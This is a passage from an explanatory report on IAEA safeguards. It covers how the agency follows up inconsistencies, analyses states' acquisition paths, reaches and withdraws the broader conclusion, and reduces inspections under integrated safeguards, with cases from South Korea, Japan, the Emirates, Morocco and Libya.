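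The IAEA would then ask the state what the building is. If the building is outside the declared site, the IAEA can ask for a description of the work there and the name of whoever does it, because the building might serve the reactor. The state must make every reasonable effort to answer. It could also settle the matter quickly by inviting inspectors in, since the Protocol allows a state to offer more access than the Protocol requires.

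Suppose instead that the state replies that the building is a storage shed and doesn't invite inspectors in. If the building is on the reactor site, inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the reactor for an inspection. They can walk through the building, take photographs, measure radiation and take swipe samples from the floors, benches and ventilation ducts. If the building is outside the site and the state has identified it in reply to the IAEA's question, inspectors can seek access only to resolve a question or inconsistency. They can then do much the same and also look at relevant production and shipping records. If the state has never identified the building, the IAEA can name the location itself and begin by taking samples there.

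If the shed were full of garden tools and the samples were clean, that would probably settle the question. Plutonium particles would leave it open, because they would not prove that anyone had separated plutonium there. Staff might have carried them over from the reactor, or the shed might hold old equipment from a declared laboratory. Inspectors would ask for an explanation and test it, perhaps by sampling the equipment and the laboratory it supposedly came from. Within 60 days of the visit, the IAEA must tell the state what it did there. It must report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

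The state might refuse to open the building. Inspectors have no power to force entry, so the IAEA would have to fall back on the comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it could seek a special inspection. It would have to consult the state immediately and get its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration, but if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to provide it without delay, even before the arbitration ends.

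If the state still refuses and has had every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board, the Board can find that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. It can then report the case to the United Nations Security Council and suspend the IAEA's technical help to the state. The Board reported North Korea in 1993, but inspectors still did not get access.

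## How does the IAEA get from evidence to a conclusion about a whole state?

The broader conclusion covers a whole country, including thousands of buildings that inspectors will never enter, so the IAEA cannot reach it by visiting and sampling every site. Instead, its staff work out how the state could obtain material for a weapon, look for signs of each step, and follow up on anything that doesn't match what the government has declared. The IAEA described this procedure in its 2013 report on safeguards at the state level and, after governments asked for more detail, in the longer *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

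### The state evaluation group

The Secretariat's Department of Safeguards has a state evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. A country officer leads the group, and the other members have expertise that suits the state, such as knowledge of enrichment if the state has an enrichment plant. The group continually reviews everything the IAEA knows about the state, a process the IAEA calls state evaluation. It also plans each year's inspections and other checks, and writes the report that proposes a conclusion.

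In 2014 the IAEA was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in states' accounts of their nuclear material, as well as about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols. Specialists check this information before the group relies on it. They compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports. If two countries run a research project together, the specialists check that both have described it the same way.

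Some comparisons use records that have little to do with nuclear power. Certain radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, and the IAEA keeps a directory of the world's radiotherapy centres. If the directory shows such machines in a country that has reported no depleted uranium, the group has reason to ask the country about them. A hospital probably didn't realise that its shielding counted as nuclear material. Nobody could make a bomb from it, but the omission would suggest that the government doesn't know about all the nuclear material on its territory.

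Analysts also use computer models to compare the particles on swipe samples with the processes the state has declared. When a sample does not match, they check for a mislabelled bag, a laboratory error or contamination from another sample before they raise the matter with the government.

### How could this state obtain material for a weapon?

Each group working on a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has the same three generic objectives: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. These correspond to the three negative findings behind the broader conclusion. The IAEA pursues all three objectives even where a state has no Additional Protocol.

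These objectives are too general to guide inspections, so the group makes them specific through acquisition path analysis. An acquisition path is a technically possible sequence of steps by which the state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. It may combine declared and hidden facilities. For each step, the group sets a technical objective, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel from a particular reactor. The analysis ends at the point where the state would have suitable material, so it does not cover bomb design.

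The analysts map paths for Canada in the same way as for a country whose neighbours distrust it, without considering whether either government wants a bomb. Intentions are hard to verify and can change with an election, whereas a reprocessing plant takes years to build. The drawback is that a path analysis does not show which states are likely to cheat.

Technical capability does affect the analysis. A country with experienced nuclear chemists could set up a secret reprocessing laboratory sooner than one without them, so the group gives more weight to paths that need such a laboratory in the first country.

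### An example: a conversion plant and a research reactor

The IAEA's 2014 document uses the example of an imaginary state with two declared facilities, a research reactor and a uranium conversion plant. The plant turns uranium concentrate into the chemical forms that fuel factories and enrichment plants need. The government could misuse the two facilities together to make plutonium. It would shape uranium from the plant into pieces called targets and irradiate them in the reactor. This would turn a little of the uranium into plutonium, which chemists could then separate.

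The IAEA sets a technical objective for each step. *IAEA Safeguards: Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper by Hibbs, Kuchinov, Rockwood and other Russian and American experts, goes through the same example and discusses how inspectors could detect the steps. The table combines the two accounts.

| Step on the path | Technical objective | Generic objective it serves | Measures that could detect the step |
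|---|---|---|---|
| Take declared uranium from the conversion plant | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Diversion of declared material | Ordinary inspections and checks of the plant's material accounts |
| Make targets in a hidden workshop | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Undeclared material or activities in the state | Environmental samples at research institutes, study of published research, complementary access |
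| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Undeclared production at a declared site | Ordinary inspections of the reactor and checks of its design |
| Separate the plutonium in a hidden laboratory | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Undeclared material or activities in the state | Environmental samples at research institutes, study of published research, complementary access |

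Inspectors know where to look for two of these steps. They can measure the uranium at the conversion plant and compare it with the records, and look for unexplained objects in and around the reactor core. The workshop and the laboratory could be anywhere, so analysts would have to find a reason to suspect a particular place, perhaps an article by local chemists on dissolving irradiated uranium.

Where a step happens can change how hard it is to detect. If the research reactor has its own hot cell, the government might separate the plutonium there instead of building a secret laboratory. Inspectors who visit the reactor could then look inside the hot cell and check whether anyone had altered its equipment.

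The reactor's power also matters. As a rough rule, a reactor makes at most about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 10-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year could make about 3 kilograms annually. The government would need nearly three years to obtain a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, and inspectors would have several chances to notice in that time. A one-megawatt reactor would take more than 25 years, so few governments would try to use one this way.

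To succeed, the government must hide all four steps, while the IAEA needs to notice only one. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each step, and those chances were independent, the inspectors would notice at least one step about 76 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government that can hide a workshop well can probably hide a laboratory too. The government might also avoid the first step by secretly buying uranium from abroad, so the group has to map that path as well.

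Most states with nuclear facilities have several plausible paths, and the group must decide which technical objectives deserve the most work. It considers what the state can technically do, how close the material in each step is to being usable in a weapon, and how well the IAEA could detect the step. It also considers how many paths an objective covers. In the example, the government could skip the targets and reprocess the reactor's spent fuel instead. It would need a reprocessing laboratory either way, so searching for one helps cover both paths. If the reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, however, someone could steal the fresh fuel without needing to reprocess anything, so inspectors would have good reason to check that fuel closely.

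### Fitting the work to the state

The group records its objectives and the measures for pursuing them in an internal IAEA document called a state-level approach. Where possible, it lists more than one measure for each objective, so that it can compare their costs or switch to another if one proves impractical. It discusses the relevant parts of the document with the government, especially those that involve visits.

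Two states with similar reactors may need different treatment, so the IAEA lets six state-specific factors influence its approach to each state and the work that follows.

| State-specific factor | An example of what the IAEA considers | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the current conclusion | Whether the state has the broader conclusion | The objectives and the measures available |
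| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Whether the state could build an enrichment plant | The acquisition paths and their priority |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material | Whether the authority does its own inspections | The scope for joint inspections and shared data |
| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures there | Whether cameras can send data to Vienna | The choice of measures and how often inspectors visit |
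| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Whether reports and visas arrive on time | The focus and amount of work |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Whether murky water makes spent fuel hard to check | The choice of measures and how staff carry them out |

The IAEA describes this list as exhaustive and says that it leaves no room for political considerations. Cooperation seems the factor most open to favouritism, and some governments worried about biased conclusions, so the IAEA tied it to duties in the agreements, such as giving inspectors access and answering questions. The factor also covers the IAEA's own conduct, including whether it reports inspection results to the state on time. A government's votes at the United Nations should therefore not affect how often inspectors visit its reactors.

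In 2014 the IAEA had state-level approaches for only 53 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It planned to write approaches for every other state, but gave priority to revising those 53. According to NTI, it finished the revisions in 2016. For a state without the conclusion, a new approach would allow some flexibility, but inspections at declared sites would still mainly follow the older facility criteria.

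Each year the group turns the approach into a plan of specific activities. If a state has a Protocol but no broader conclusion yet, the plan must include work on every technical objective along every plausible path. For declared facilities, the group can express its goal as a probability of detecting a diversion within a given time. The group has no comparable number for hidden facilities and describes the level of work in more general terms.

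Plans can go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as when inspectors arrive to check some material and nobody with a crane licence is available to move it. After each activity, the group assesses whether the activity met the technical objective, and can add another visit if it did not.

### Following up what does not fit

The IAEA will not draw a conclusion until it has addressed what it calls "anomalies, questions and inconsistencies". Many are trivial, such as an arithmetic error in an inventory report. Others could point to undeclared nuclear activity, and the IAEA may not know at first which kind it has found.

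Suppose university chemists publish an article about experiments with uranium metal, but the state's inventory lists no nuclear material at their university. Analysts would consider whether the journal is reputable and whether the results make technical sense. If the article seemed credible and relevant to safeguards, the group could write to the government for an explanation, or arrange an inspection or complementary access.

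The government might reply that the university had overlooked 200 grams of natural uranium, and send a corrected inventory. The amount is tiny, but the group would still want to know where the uranium came from and whether the same supplier had sent any to other laboratories. If the supplier's records and a visit to the university supported the government's account, the group could consider the matter settled. If the records showed a delivery of 20 kilograms, the group would have to find the rest.

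Information from other governments goes through the same process. The IAEA has found some of it accurate and some not credible. The agency says that in most cases it can finish assessing the information and resolve the concern.

### What must the IAEA finish first?

If a state has an Additional Protocol but is still waiting for the broader conclusion, the IAEA reports in its published findings that evaluations "remained ongoing". These evaluations end when the Secretariat judges that it has done enough verification, has evaluated all its information and has no remaining safeguards concerns.

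These conditions leave a good deal to the IAEA's judgement. It has no formula for how many complementary accesses are enough to rule out a hidden laboratory. It can also draw the conclusion while minor matters remain open. A late report from a hospital would not necessarily prevent the conclusion, but an unexplained particle of highly enriched uranium might well do so.

Neither of the IAEA's two documents sets a deadline for a first conclusion. With a deadline, a government with something to hide could stall until time ran out. But an honest government cannot know when to expect a result, and other countries cannot tell from the annual Statement alone whether a delay comes from the state, the IAEA's workload or a serious unanswered question.

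### Who decides?

The state evaluation group sets out its analysis, findings and proposed conclusion in a State Evaluation Report. Colleagues in the division responsible for inspections in that state review the report, and the division's director must approve it. A departmental committee and its subcommittee then examine it, while a separate section that assesses the effectiveness of safeguards checks its quality. These reviews matter because the group is partly judging whether work it planned itself was adequate.

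The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who considers it. The Director General then reports the Secretariat's conclusions for all states to the Board in the annual Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board takes note of the report without voting on each state. When the Board approves a safeguards agreement, it authorises the Director General to carry out the agreement, which includes drawing the yearly conclusion.

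The Secretariat can also decide that it lacks the basis for a conclusion it has drawn before, as it did for one state in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020).

Leaving the decision to the Secretariat makes it harder for governments to trade votes over a finding. The IAEA's statute also forbids its staff to take instructions from governments. The drawback is that most governments see little of the reasoning, because they receive the conclusion for each state but not the evaluation report behind it. Hibbs and colleagues argue that the IAEA could describe its internal procedures more fully without revealing anything sensitive.

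### How long does a first conclusion take?

The IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco, but it took very different lengths of time to do so after their Additional Protocols entered into force.

| State | Protocol in force | First broader conclusion | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 1999 | 2004 | 4 to 5 years |
| United Arab Emirates | December 2010 | For 2022 | 12 years |
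| Morocco | 2011 | For 2024 | 13 years |

The IAEA's list of the Emirates' agreements gives the date of the country's Protocol, and the conference paper *UAE Safeguards Experience to Facilitate IAEA Activities* gives the year of the first conclusion. For Morocco, both years come from Assahifa's *Morocco Receives Top Recognition from IAEA for Nuclear Safeguards Compliance*. The IAEA publishes its findings the following year, so the last two waits would be somewhat longer if measured to publication.

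The size of a country's nuclear industry cannot explain these differences. Japan had by far the largest of the three and waited the shortest time. Inspectors had worked there for decades, which probably helped. The IAEA also stood to save a lot of inspection work once Japan had the conclusion.

The Emirates, by contrast, built its nuclear industry while the IAEA was evaluating the country. It had a small quantities protocol before it moved to full safeguards and opened the Barakah nuclear power station. The group therefore had to assess new facilities, new suppliers and a new national authority as they appeared. The Emirates has kept the conclusion every year since first receiving it, through 2025, as Rasheed reports in *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year* (2026).

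Morocco's wait is harder to explain because the country has only one small research reactor. In Middle East Online's *Morocco achieves highest IAEA nuclear assurance level*, the national regulator credits the country's strong regulation and openness. That may explain why Morocco received the conclusion, but not why it took 13 years. The IAEA may have had unanswered questions or more urgent work elsewhere.

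Long waits are common. In 2014, 54 states had a Protocol in force but not the broader conclusion, and together they held only about 2 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards. By 2025 the number of such states had risen to 63, because more states had brought Protocols into force than had received a first conclusion. Many of those waiting have few officials to answer the IAEA's questions, and the IAEA would save little inspection work by finishing their evaluations quickly.

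## What becomes lighter once a state has the conclusion?

Once a state has the broader conclusion, inspectors can visit its power reactors and fuel stores less often and check some of the material there less thoroughly. The IAEA calls this arrangement integrated safeguards. It combines ordinary inspections with Additional Protocol measures, and most of the reduction in inspections involves material that would need further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon.

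The Secretariat presented its plan, the Conceptual Framework for Integrated Safeguards, to the Board in March 2002 after three years of work. The plan was partly meant to save money. According to the IAEA's background note on the meeting, the Protocol had made safeguards more expensive, largely because state evaluation needs so many staff. The IAEA hoped savings at declared sites would cover part of the increase, though the Director General told the Board that effectiveness had to come before cost.

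Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA looks for hidden activity first and reduces its inspections afterwards. This order followed a precedent in Iraq, according to a history of safeguards by Bytchkov and Carlson (2024). After 1991, inspections under Security Council resolutions replaced routine safeguards there, and the IAEA planned to resume them only when it could conclude that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material or activities left.

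### Why a search for hidden plants affects declared fuel

A government would need a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from a power reactor's spent fuel, because the plutonium is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium fuel would also need further processing, usually in an enrichment plant, before it could be used in a weapon.

Because the 1991 criteria assumed that a state might have a hidden plant of this kind, inspectors had to check spent fuel often enough to notice a theft before the plant could finish processing it. If the IAEA has good reason to believe that no such plant exists, detecting a theft becomes less urgent, because the government would still have to build the plant, which would give inspectors and analysts more time to notice.

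Some invented numbers show how the trade works. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the removal of spent fuel in time, and the IAEA has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden reprocessing plant. If the two chances are independent, a government that needs both the fuel and the plant will escape notice 8 per cent of the time. If the Protocol raises the chance of finding the plant to 84 per cent, inspectors could let their chance of noticing the removal fall to 50 per cent, and the government would still escape notice 8 per cent of the time.

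The weak point in this argument is the 84 per cent, because the IAEA cannot calculate its chance of finding a hidden plant the way it can calculate its chance of detecting missing fuel. It has to judge whether its search was good enough. If that judgement is too optimistic, the lighter checks at the reactor also give less protection than the IAEA believes.

The argument does not apply to separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state that already has one of these materials does not need a reprocessing or enrichment plant to make a weapon, so confidence that no such plant exists does not justify checking the material less often.

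### Which deadlines become longer

The IAEA sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which is the longest it aims to let a diversion go undetected. It bases these goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Plutonium metal would take about seven to ten days, and pure plutonium oxide one to three weeks.

These estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised with substitute materials and assembled the rest of the bomb. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, allows longer detection times where the IAEA has concluded, and continues to conclude, that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

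The table gives the original goals as IAEA (2014) lists them. "Direct-use" material can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. The plutonium in spent fuel counts as direct-use because it already exists, even though someone would have to separate it from the fuel.

| Material | What a government would still need to do | Original timeliness goal | Effect of the broader conclusion |
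|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Convert it and shape it into weapon parts | One month | No general reason to lengthen the goal |
| Irradiated direct-use material, such as spent fuel | Reprocess it first | Three months | Goal lengthens, usually to one year |
| Indirect-use material, such as natural and low-enriched uranium | Enrich it, or irradiate it and reprocess it | One year | Goal is already long, but inspectors can do less at each site |

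Specialists usually say the period for spent fuel lengthens from three months to a year. The IAEA's 2014 document refers less specifically to "some reduction in the frequency and intensity" of checks at declared facilities. The exact arrangements depend on the state and the facility.

The old criteria called for inspectors to close a reactor's material accounts every 12 months. Inspectors can check the fuel in the core most easily when the reactor is open for refuelling, but many light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, run for more than a year between refuellings. Bytchkov and Carlson explain that the IAEA may wait for refuelling to close the accounts if it is satisfied with its work on the other steps towards obtaining plutonium, such as looking for signs that the state could reprocess fuel.

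*The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), examines whether the categories of nuclear material limit how much effort the IAEA can save on less sensitive material, and whether they prevent stricter checks where those would be desirable.

### From scheduled visits to random ones

Inspectors used to check a typical power reactor's whole inventory once a year, which could reveal a slow theft of small amounts. Between those checks they made shorter visits to catch any sudden removal of a lot of fuel soon after it happened. Because the goal was to detect such a removal within three months, a reactor needed about four visits a year.

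Under integrated safeguards, the yearly inventory check remains, but the IAEA can replace many of the interim visits with fewer, randomly chosen ones, announced at short notice or not at all. An operator who knows that inspectors come every March, June, September and December can plan to remove material the day after they leave. If inspectors might come in any week, the operator can't know when removing material would be safe.

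Random visits are especially useful at factories that handle uranium as powder or gas, because material moves through them constantly. Inspectors who come on fixed dates see only what is there on those dates. The operator can send the IAEA regular "mailbox" declarations, which are electronic records of what the plant has received, processed and shipped. Each record is time-stamped, and the operator cannot take it back. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare some of the records with the drums on the floor. An operator who wanted to hide a missing drum would have to enter a false record before knowing whether anyone would check it.

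Cameras and radiation detectors can also replace some inspection work. By the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 monitoring systems sending data from 123 facilities in 22 states. It had short-notice inspection schemes at 46 facilities in 13 states and could make unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. It also uses these techniques in states without the broader conclusion. Some of the facilities were in nuclear-weapon states, and one of the states with short-notice inspections had only an item-specific agreement.

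Fewer inspections do not always mean less trouble for an operator. A plant can arrange its work around a visit scheduled months ahead, but for a random one it needs someone available to escort the inspectors and open the store. Remote cameras need power and maintenance, and IAEA staff in Vienna have to review the recordings. The IAEA consults the state and the operator about these practical conditions before introducing such measures.

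### An illustration with twenty reactors

In a hypothetical country with 20 power reactors, inspectors on the old schedule visit each reactor four times a year, for a total of 80 visits. Under the lighter arrangement, they check each reactor's inventory once a year and make random visits to a fifth of the reactors. The 20 inventory checks and four random visits add up to 24 visits, 70 per cent fewer than before. These numbers are illustrative, and the IAEA does not apply one fixed rate of random visits to every country.

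Suppose the government removes two spent fuel assemblies from one reactor the day after an inventory check. Two assemblies from a large light-water reactor can hold a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors would return within three months under the old schedule, but under the new one they might not return for a year. The chance of a random visit to that reactor before then is only one in five.

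The government would improve the inspectors' chances if it spread the theft over more sites. If it took fuel from three reactors at the start of the year, the four random visits would include at least one of those reactors about 51 per cent of the time. But it has little reason to use several reactors when one holds all the fuel it needs.

On its own, the new schedule is therefore clearly weaker against a quick theft of spent fuel. If the government had a hidden reprocessing plant, it might finish separating the plutonium before anyone counted the assemblies. If it had no plant, inspectors would discover the theft while the government was still holding two highly radioactive assemblies it could not use. The case for cutting the 56 visits depends on the IAEA being right that the state has no hidden plant.

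The IAEA can use some of the time it saves to look for such a plant. Its plan for a state under integrated safeguards covers both inspections and complementary access, so it might use a few of the days saved at reactors to visit laboratories with hot cells. It can use the remaining time in other countries or for analysis at headquarters.

### How much effort does the IAEA save?

By 2014 the IAEA was applying integrated safeguards in 53 states, including Japan, Canada, South Korea, and European Union members such as Germany, Spain and Sweden. The 2014 document compares these states' share of the world's safeguarded material with their share of the safeguards budget.

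| States in 2014 | Number of states | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Additional Protocol in force, waiting for the broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

For the same amount of material, the IAEA spent about six times as much in states waiting for the conclusion as in states under integrated safeguards, and at least 15 times as much in states without a Protocol. The IAEA cites these figures as evidence that the new approach made safeguards more efficient.

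These per-tonne figures probably exaggerate the effect of the conclusion. An inspector who flies to a country with one small research reactor needs days to check a few kilograms of uranium, and in a similar time could check hundreds of tonnes of spent fuel at a large storage pond. Countries with large nuclear industries would therefore have cost less per tonne to inspect under the old rules too. The 55 states with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement also included Iran, where inspectors were doing an unusual amount of work in 2014.

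The average state under integrated safeguards still took about six times as much of the budget as the average state waiting for the conclusion, because it had much more to inspect. A fairer test would compare the days inspectors spent at the same facilities before and after the move to integrated safeguards, and would also count the extra work at headquarters.

The saving matters because the IAEA has more to inspect each year. In its 2013 report on safeguards at the state level, the IAEA said that the number of facilities and the amount of material under safeguards were growing while its budget was tight. An inspector who no longer makes three interim visits to a Canadian reactor can work at a new plant elsewhere. States with the conclusion offered the best opportunity to save effort, because they held most of the material and the IAEA had the most information about them.

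### What the state still has to do

A state with the broader conclusion still has all its obligations, even under integrated safeguards. It must keep accounts of its nuclear material, report changes and update its Protocol declarations every year. It also remains bound by its promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

Inspectors can still ask for complementary access, on the same grounds and with the same notice as before. The IAEA still relies mainly on material accounting and checks at declared facilities to conclude that nobody has diverted declared material. It also continues to focus on material that a government could quickly use in a weapon, so a store of separated plutonium in Japan gets much closer attention than spent fuel at a power station.

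The IAEA does not give up any rights when it reduces inspections. A comprehensive safeguards agreement sets a maximum amount of routine inspection for each facility, which for some types of facility is far more than the IAEA normally needs. Integrated safeguards let it work further below that maximum. If a question comes up, it can increase inspections up to the maximum without needing a new agreement with the state. It can do the same if the Secretariat can no longer draw the broader conclusion for that state.

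The IAEA can more easily reduce inspections because it can later restore them. If a government's answers become evasive, inspectors can resume interim visits to a reactor within weeks. They cannot go back and make the visits they skipped, although seals, camera recordings and the next inventory check may show whether anything happened in the meantime.

### Why do some states have the conclusion but not the lighter inspections?

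Under its own definition, the IAEA "may" apply integrated safeguards to a state that has received its first broader conclusion, but the move is not automatic. The Secretariat must first prepare a state-level approach for that state.

A state can have the conclusion and see little change at its reactors until the IAEA has replaced its old arrangements, which can take time. If the plan relies on unannounced inspections, the IAEA may want to test them first. Inspectors need to be able to enter a power station without an appointment, and the operator needs to know whom to call when they arrive. Remote monitoring may need new equipment and a secure connection.

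In 2014 the Secretariat still had to write approaches for several states that already had the conclusion. It wrote eight of them in 2016, according to the IAEA's annual report for that year, as quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018*. Bytchkov and Cooley report in *IAEA Safeguards System* that 67 of the 69 states with the conclusion had an approach by the end of 2019. The delay in covering these states seems to have come mostly from the time needed to prepare each approach.

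A state with a small nuclear industry can still have integrated safeguards. The 53 states that had them in 2014 included the Holy See, Palau and the Seychelles, which have no reactors to inspect. Switching to integrated safeguards can save very little in such states, so the IAEA has less reason to hurry.

### How the IAEA revised its first approaches

The first approaches under integrated safeguards were a compromise. Inspectors at declared facilities still worked mainly from the old criteria, with fewer visits and less demanding targets, and the IAEA added a separate plan for finding undeclared activity. Bytchkov and Cooley call this a "formal superposition" of two sets of procedures. The IAEA came to think its staff focused too much on completing the listed tasks and too little on what the tasks were meant to detect.

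Under the revised approaches, the IAEA starts its planning with the state's acquisition paths. For states with the conclusion, the yearly plan does not have to cover every technical objective on every plausible path. Suppose a country could make plutonium either by reprocessing spent fuel or by irradiating uranium targets in a research reactor. Inspectors might concentrate on spent fuel one year and on the research reactor the next, while analysts watched for signs of a reprocessing plant in both years. The IAEA does not have this flexibility for states still waiting for the conclusion.

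The IAEA said in 2013 that inspectors generally did less field work under this method than under the original integrated approaches. It no longer used the old criteria to decide how much to inspect in these states, but it kept parts of them as instructions for particular tasks, such as checking the inventory of a light-water reactor.

In 2012 several governments complained that the Board had never properly reviewed or approved the wider idea of planning safeguards for a state as a whole. Other governments feared favouritism. The Secretariat responded with reports in 2013 and 2014.

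The revised approaches were difficult to apply consistently. The IAEA treats a path as technically plausible if the state could use it to obtain a significant quantity of weapon-usable material within five years. For example, two groups evaluating countries with similar chemical industries might estimate that building a reprocessing laboratory and separating enough plutonium would take four years in one country and six in the other. The first group would plan inspections and analysis to cover that path, and the second could leave it out, even if the estimates differed only because the analysts judged the chemists' skills differently.

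The Secretariat sent the Board a report on its experience with these states in July 2018 and kept changing its procedures afterwards. In 2023 the IAEA told its General Conference that it had standardised more of the path analysis, including how staff assess a state's nuclear capabilities and choose technical objectives. It had also linked inspection planning more closely to the continuing evaluation of each state. These changes suggest that different groups had been drawing up their plans in different ways, as critics had feared, but they do not show that anyone had favoured particular governments.

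Bytchkov and Cooley think the IAEA should go further by setting performance targets and reporting more fully on whether it has met them. No independent body has assessed how effective or efficient the approaches are, and even the state concerned does not receive the full text of its own approach. Without fuller reporting, other governments can see that there are fewer inspections but have to rely on the Secretariat's judgment that the chance of detecting a violation has not fallen too far.

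### Do exporters require the conclusion?

Some export rules require an Additional Protocol, which is a much easier condition to meet than the broader conclusion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export controls, has applied such a rule to enrichment and reprocessing technology since 2011. Its guidelines call for the buyer to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force. They also allow a temporary alternative for states with a suitable regional system of nuclear accounting, such as Argentina and Brazil. For ordinary reactors and fuel, the guidelines generally require a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol.

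Individual exporters can be stricter. Australia, for example, makes the Protocol a condition for selling its uranium to states without nuclear weapons. Neither Australia's policy nor the suppliers' guidelines require the buyer to have the broader conclusion.

The difference matters most to countries that are new to nuclear power. A government can decide to bring a Protocol into force, but it can't control when the Secretariat finishes its evaluation. The United Arab Emirates waited 12 years for the conclusion and built most of its Barakah reactors during that time. Suppliers could not have sold it the reactors if they had insisted on the conclusion first.

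A stricter rule would also have excluded the 63 states still waiting for the conclusion in 2025, and buyers and sellers would have pressured the Secretariat each time it judged whether an evaluation was complete. Governments did attach larger political consequences to the conclusion in one case, when they made it a possible trigger for sanctions relief for Iran.

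## When has the conclusion been withheld or lost?

A state must qualify for the broader conclusion every year, and one state that had it for 2018 did not qualify for 2019. A state loses the conclusion when the Secretariat moves its name from one published list to another, which requires no Board vote or accusation.

States seldom lose the broader conclusion once they have it. From 2019 to 2025 the Secretariat decided roughly 500 times whether to renew a state's conclusion, and the published lists and totals suggest that only two states, Libya and Ukraine, lost it. Many more states have waited for a first conclusion, some for over 20 years.

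### Why the number has stopped growing

The conclusion covered 70 states for 2018 and 69 for 2019. The number rose to 72 for 2020 and 2021, 74 for 2022 and 2023, and 75 for 2024 and 2025. The total grew by only five in the seven years after 2018, whereas the IAEA had added more than three states a year on average between 1999 and 2018.

Six states that lacked the conclusion for 2019 had it by the IAEA's Statement for 2023: El Salvador, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates. Morocco followed in 2024. Those seven gains and two losses account for the whole change.

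The number of states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol grew from 129 in 2018 to 138 in 2025, and the share of them with the conclusion was about 54 per cent in both years, so the slowdown does not mean that the IAEA has become suspicious of more countries. The IAEA had also drawn the conclusion for most states with large nuclear industries by 2018. Of the 62 states still waiting in 2019, 43 had small quantities protocols. By 2023, Mexico and Ukraine were the only states still waiting that had nuclear power stations.

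Unless states such as Argentina and Brazil bring an Additional Protocol into force, the number of states with the broader conclusion can grow mainly by adding countries where the IAEA has little to inspect.

### South Korea's secret experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. Its first declarations were due six months later, and in August the government disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without reporting it. The government had also acknowledged in 2004 that scientists separated a little plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul in the early 1980s.

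The Director General reported the quantities to the Board in November 2004. The laser experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to about 10 per cent uranium-235 on average, and to 77 per cent in a very small part. The plutonium came to about 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity. South Korea had also made about 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it, and the scientists used some of it in the laser experiments.

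These amounts were too small to make a weapon. The experiments were still serious because the scientists had secretly practised enrichment and plutonium separation, the two hardest steps towards a bomb. The government said the scientists had acted on their own initiative.

The IAEA already had some clues, including traces of plutonium in swipe samples that inspectors took at the Seoul reactor in 1997. Before the Protocol took effect, inspectors had also asked to visit the laser laboratory, and South Korea had at first refused. Once the Protocol was in force, the government had to declare the research and could no longer easily refuse a visit. It probably judged that inspectors would find out anyway.

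On 26 November 2004 the Board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea had cooperated, and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, later argued that the Board should have made a formal finding, because its leniency set a bad precedent.

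The Secretariat drew its first broader conclusion for South Korea for 2007, about four years after the Protocol took effect. The Emirates waited 12 years and Morocco 13, although neither had admitted to anything similar. The admission may even have helped by giving inspectors specific laboratories to visit, scientists to interview and samples to compare with the government's account. South Korea also had a large nuclear power industry, so the IAEA had the same incentive to finish as it had in Japan. South Korea was still on the list for 2023.

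### How Libya lost the conclusion

Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and its Additional Protocol entered into force in August 2006. It later received the broader conclusion and still had it for 2018.

In the summary of its report for 2019, the IAEA said it could not draw the broader conclusion for one state that had previously had it. The summary did not name the state, but it was evidently Libya, which had moved to the list of states with the narrower conclusion. Removing Libya from the 70 states that had the broader conclusion in 2018 leaves exactly the 69 states that had it in 2019.

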